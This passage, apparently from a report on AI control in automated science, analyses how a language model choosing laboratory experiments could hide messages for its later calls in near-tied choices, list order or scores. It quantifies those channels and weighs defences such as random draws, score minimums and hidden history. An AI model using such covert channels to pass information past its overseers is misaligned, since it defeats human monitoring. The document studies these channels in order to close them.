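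In the earlier example, an additive might speed up the enzyme by stabilising it or only by changing the acidity. If the two theories are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty. Suppose the laboratory adds more of the additive while holding acidity constant, and the rate has a 90% chance of rising under the first theory and a 10% chance under the second. Whether or not the rate rises, one theory becomes 90% likely, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If the acidity is free to change too, the rate might have a 90% chance of rising under both theories, and the expected gain would be zero.

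### Why so many experiments score alike

Testing the additive at 4.2 units would separate these theories about as well as testing it at 4.1. Even the best design is not necessarily unique (*Properties of using Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, 2020). The number of designs that are almost equally good grows quickly when the laboratory runs many experiments at once. If it chooses 96 mixtures from a menu of 1,000, there are about $10^{136}$ possible sets.

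Software cannot find the best set by adding up the scores of single mixtures. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) shows that the information from two experiments is not in general the sum of what each provides, because the second may repeat what the first revealed. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) found that taking the highest individual scorers produced redundant batches that were sometimes worse than random ones. Their method adds one item at a time and scores each by what it contributes to the batch so far. It is a $1 - 1/e$ approximation, so the batch should have at least 63% of the best possible score. There are $10^{136}$ possible sets, too many to check how much better the best one is.

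The scores are also uncertain because software usually estimates them by simulating outcomes. In the enzyme example, each simulation contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits if the more likely result occurs and $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits if it does not. The average is 0.53 bits, but the values vary so much that 10,000 simulations leave a standard error of about 0.01 bits, or 2% of the score.

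Realistic problems are harder because the software must also estimate the denominator, which was 0.5 in this example, and that takes a second layer of simulation. With $N$ simulations in the outer layer and $M$ in the inner one, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives a mean squared error of order $a/N + b/M^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. When $M$ is small, the estimate is also too high on average, according to *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (2026). Two sets of experiments whose scores differ by 1% are effectively tied. If the model always favoured one of them for an unscientific reason, a reviewer could not fault its choice.

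### One correct probability, many good experiments

The Scientist AI design restricts this freedom in both the probabilities it computes and the generator that turns them into experiments. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues required each query to have only one valid probability. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden agent would have "degrees of freedom" to choose whichever suited its aims. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues express this requirement through the training objective, which is zero for the exact Bayesian posterior and positive for every other Predictor.

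The requirement does not determine an answer when a query's premise is impossible, for example that additive C both doubled and halved the rate in the same well. A conditional probability is the probability that the premise and the answer are both true, divided by the probability of the premise, so an impossible premise gives zero divided by zero. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that rejects queries with impossible or extremely unlikely premises.

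Because information gain is calculated from probabilities, each experiment also has one correct score at the ideal optimum. Many experiments can have nearly the same score, however, so the scores do not settle which one to run. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem with the self-fulfilling forecasts described earlier. They have ordinary code outside the Predictor choose among those forecasts, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

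For experiments, the 2025 design uses a separate generator based on a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes this as a network that learns to sample candidates from a distribution defined by a reward. Here the reward is information gain. To estimate it, the system samples a candidate experiment, then a theory it rates as plausible, then an outcome that the theory predicts. It calculates how much more likely the outcome is under that theory than on average across theories, and uses the logarithm of this ratio as a training target for a second network. Because the targets are noisy, the second network learns to predict their average, which is the information gain. The system can then use these predictions to train the generator with little computation.

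In the simplest version, the generator picks experiment $e$ with a probability proportional to its gain $G(e)$:

$$p(e) = \frac{G(e)}{\sum_{e'} G(e')}.$$

Bengio and colleagues ask only that the probability increase with the gain, and strict proportionality could work badly. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 good sets, there are a million sets that are each a tenth as informative. With strict proportionality, the generator would pick a good set only 1% of the time. *PowerEvaluationBALD* (2021) raises each score to a power before sampling and reports good results with a power of about five, which would raise the chance of picking a good set in this example to 99%. A very large power would leave little randomness, because the generator would almost always pick the highest-scoring set.

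### What approximation error leaves open

A perfectly trained generator would leave the model no choice, because the data and theories would fix the probability of each experiment and a random draw would select one. A real generator only approximates those probabilities, and its errors could depend on a message being passed on from an earlier call.

Small errors do surprisingly little harm if the laboratory samples. Say the errors raise or lower the probability of each of the 1,000 good sets by a fraction $\varepsilon$, in a pattern that depends on the message. The draw then conveys at most about

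$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2 \ln 2}$$

bits. For errors of 2%, that is 0.0003 bits per round. Raising the scores to the fifth power turns errors of 2% into errors of about 10%, but the limit is still only 0.007 bits. If the laboratory instead always ran the highest-scoring set, the same 2% errors could put any of the near-equal sets on top, and all 10 bits would return.

Large errors are more worrying. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a generator may miss whole regions of good candidates because it never encountered them in training. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) reports that GFlowNets often get stuck on the good candidates they found early. If the message determined which half of the 1,000 sets a generator ignored, its choice could convey one bit, and if the message determined a single set that it always settled on, its choice could convey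 all 10. Staff can look for this by running the generator many times on one record with different random numbers and checking how varied the experiments are.

### Where the random numbers come from

A model that controlled the random draw could hide a message in its choice of experiments even if it picked each set with exactly the intended probability. In Zamir's method for hiding messages in text, described earlier, a message determined the "random" numbers, yet each word kept its normal probability. Tests of how often the model picked each set would likewise find nothing unusual. The laboratory therefore has to supply the random numbers, after the model has finished its part of the work.

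The laboratory should also keep those numbers out of the record. Otherwise, if the model had ordered the list, the number and the chosen set could together reveal up to the full 10 bits about the order to a later call given both. Sorting the list into canonical form before the draw also prevents this leak.

### Letting the model score a list

In a language-model laboratory with no trained generator, the simplest restriction is to let the model score experiments but not design them. Software draws up 1,000 candidate sets of experiments, perhaps by building each around a different random mixture, and the model scores each set. If the laboratory then runs the highest-scoring set, the model keeps most of its freedom to choose, because it can put any near-tied set first with a tiny change to one score.

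The laboratory can mostly keep messages out of the choice by drawing at random, with equal probability, from all the sets of experiments that score within 5% of the best. If the best set would yield 20 bits of information about the chemistry, every set in the draw would yield at least 19, so the average loss in that round cannot exceed 5%. It is 2.5% if the scores are spread evenly across the band. The 5% limit holds only if the scores are accurate. Unlike a free choice among tied experiments, the scores can be checked, because information gain has a correct value once the theories and their probabilities are written down. Another system can recompute a sample of the scores and look for errors.

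The model also influences which sets qualify. By marking some down, it could shrink the draw to a few sets, or to one. The laboratory can prevent this by setting a minimum. If at least $m$ of the $K$ sets must stay in the draw, the choice conveys at most

$$\log_2 (K/m)$$

bits. Keeping 500 of 1,000 sets limits the model to one bit per round. Keeping 900 limits it to 0.15 bits, or 2.9 bits over the 19 rounds that a later call can read. That is too little for the 8.3 bits that mark the model's place in a plan, but enough to tell two plans apart. A high minimum also has a scientific price, because when fewer than 900 sets are within 5% of the best, the software has to admit worse ones.

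The scores themselves must not go back to the model. A thousand scores of three freely chosen digits could hold nearly 10,000 bits, more than eight times as much as the entire original record for a round.

### Mixing in random choices

A laboratory may not want to give up the model's own choices entirely. It could keep them in some rounds and substitute a random set from the 1,000 in others. Let $r$ be the share of choices it replaces and $K$ the number of options. If a later call cannot tell which rounds are random, the chance that it sees the set the model chose is $q = 1 - r + r/K$, and the capacity is

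$$\log_2 K + q \log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2 (r/K).$$

For 1,000 options, this gives:

| Share of choices replaced | Bits per round | Rounds needed for 8.3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 16 |
| 99% | 0.02 | About 350 |
| All | 0 | Never |

Replacing half of the choices with random ones delays a short message by only two rounds. Even if 90% are replaced, the message could arrive before the end of a 20-round project. These figures assume the best possible code and a reader that never makes mistakes, so a real model would probably need longer. Still, occasional randomisation is a weak defence, and a laboratory worried about messages in the choice of experiments should randomise nearly every round.

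Drawing experiments at random may not worsen results much. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) compared filling a batch with the individual top scorers to drawing items at random, with better odds for higher scores. The random draws did better and matched some methods that take much more computing, probably because they avoid near-duplicates. This advantage would shrink in a laboratory that already scores each set of 96 as a whole.

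### Giving the choice to another system

The laboratory could also let a statistical rule choose the experiments instead of the language model. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested this on a scale close to the running example. They replayed 36 existing datasets on protein variants, starting with 96 measurements and adding 96 in each of six rounds. A language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main tests, could edit the settings of a small predictor, choose the next measurements, or do both. The fixed rule in the table, upper confidence bound, picks the variants with the highest total of predicted quality plus an allowance for uncertainty.

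| Who edits the predictor | Who chooses the measurements | Ranking score | Recovery of top variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Random draw | 0.603 | 0.349 |
| Nobody | Fixed rule | 0.589 | 0.383 |
| Nobody | Language model | 0.591 | 0.377 |
| Language model | Random draw | 0.647 | 0.358 |
| Language model | Fixed rule | 0.576 | 0.406 |
| Language model | Language model | 0.590 | 0.391 |

Both scores are averages over rounds three to six. The ranking score measures how well the predictor orders unseen variants, and recovery measures how many of the best ones it places near the top. Letting the language model choose the measurements gave no detectable advantage over the fixed rule. The model was more useful as an editor. When measurements were chosen at random, so the choice could not carry a message, its edits produced the best ranking score in the table. The fixed rule was better for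 finding top variants.

The comparisons that favour editing were exploratory, and all the data came from past experiments. Editing the predictor changes the numbers the fixed rule uses, so the model still has some indirect influence over the choice of experiments. In Zeng and Luo's set-up, the model could change only 15 fields, and most edits were kept only if they improved predictions on the existing data. The model still saw its own edit history, which a laboratory would have to treat as part of the record.

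Language models sometimes choose experiments better than statistical rules do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with published statistical methods on seven datasets. With full chemical information, the language models beat the best statistical method on two of the datasets, but no configuration was reliably better across all seven. A laboratory that takes the choice of experiments away from the model might therefore get worse results on some problems, and it would be hard to know in advance which ones.

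Splitting the choice of experiments between a language model and a smaller network can even improve results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) studied searches for genes that affect a given trait of a cell. Each search had ten rounds of 100 genes. It measured success by enrichment, the number of relevant genes found divided by the number expected from random picks. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 4.71, and AssayFormer, a small network trained on 1,349 past searches, reached 4.83. When Gemini chose for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the remaining seven, enrichment rose to 5.67, because the language model knew the literature and the network was better at learning from results.

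This arrangement leaves few ways for a hidden message to affect later choices. The language model chooses no genes after round 3. AssayFormer's input is a description of the search and an unordered list of genes and results, so a message can't reach it through prose, spare digits or the order of a list. But its training included reward for results over all ten rounds, and delayed reward of this kind can teach a system to leave information for its later choices, as the loan experiment showed with summaries. Edwards and colleagues were not looking for this and report no sign of it. A laboratory that adds a second designer for safety should still check how that designer was trained.

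### Hiding who proposed an experiment

If people or other systems propose some of the experiments, the laboratory can mix all the results together and remove the names. This follows advice from Bengio and colleagues to leave any reference to the AI out of a query. Removing the names usually loses little scientific information, because the meaning of a measured rate depends on the mixture and the conditions, whoever chose them. An exception is when the proposer knew something the record omits, such as a fault in an enzyme batch.

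Hiding which rounds are random reduces the leak by only about one bit per round. When random sets replace half of the model's choices, 4.0 bits per round get through if the reader cannot tell which rounds are random. If it can tell, it ignores those rounds, and 5.0 bits get through. A frozen model may also be able to identify the random rounds by reconstructing its own earlier proposals.

### Showing the model less history

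If the laboratory stops showing earlier rounds to later calls, those calls cannot read any messages in them, but they also lose the evidence the rounds contain. The basic reason to keep the rounds, given in *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems*, is that a design that adapts to earlier results should do at least as well as one fixed in advance.

The loss is greatest for conclusions that build up slowly. Suppose salt has a small effect on the enzyme, and each round adds a little evidence of it. With all 19 finished rounds, the effect is three standard errors above zero, which most scientists would take seriously. With only the last five, the standard error is nearly twice as large, so the same effect is about 1.5 standard errors above zero and looks like noise. The same mistake would recur in every later call, since no call includes more than five rounds.

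Experiments have had mixed results on how much language models lose in practice. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) limited an agent's access to its history in several ways, and nearly every limit made its search worse. On every task, removing past observations did more damage than removing the agent's running notes about its beliefs. This is fairly good news for a laboratory, which can do without the notes more easily than the observations.

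Edwards and colleagues hid the results of earlier rounds but kept the list of genes the model had already chosen. Gemini's enrichment fell from 4.71 to 4.38 (7%) and GLM-5.1's from 4.00 to 3.65 (9%), so these models evidently relied mostly on what they already knew about the genes. AssayFormer, which was trained to use results, depended on them much more. For a laboratory worried about messages, this test hid the wrong part of the record, because it removed the results and kept the model's choices.

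Akke and colleagues came closer to a usable safeguard. They removed the raw history from the prompt and let the model consult a statistical tool that had access to all the data. The tool recommended candidates, but the model still picked the final batch. Performance rose on some datasets and fell on others, and seven datasets were too few to establish an average difference. The models also explored more widely. When the prompt included the history, they had clustered their proposals around mixtures already listed there, even when their stated aim was to explore.

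That habit may explain an older result. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) concluded from tests with randomised outcomes that language models did not use experimental feedback. Akke and colleagues suggest that the models may have been following the experiments in the prompt, which shuffling the outcomes does not change. If so, an earlier call can steer a later one through the mixtures it put in the record, without using a code.

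In Zeng and Luo's tests, the language model may hardly have needed the history. Asking it for one recommendation in the first round worked about as well as consulting it in all six, although the study was too small to show that the two were equal. The predictor still learned from every new measurement. If a laboratory consulted a language model only in the first round, the model would not be called again to read any message left in the records.

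These tests lasted at most ten rounds, and most of them used proteins, genes or reactions that chemists and biologists have written about at length. Hiding the history would probably hurt performance more on unfamiliar chemistry, where a model has less prior knowledge. The tests also provide little evidence about discoveries that depend on connecting a result in round 2 with another in round 17.

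For evidence that builds slowly, like the salt effect, the laboratory can keep a running statistical summary of all the rounds and show the model this summary instead of the old experiments. If the summary gives the probability that salt matters, rounded to the nearest tenth, it has 11 possible values and can carry at most 3.5 bits. The model would still learn about the effect, but it could no longer find patterns in the old measurements that the summary wasn't designed to report.
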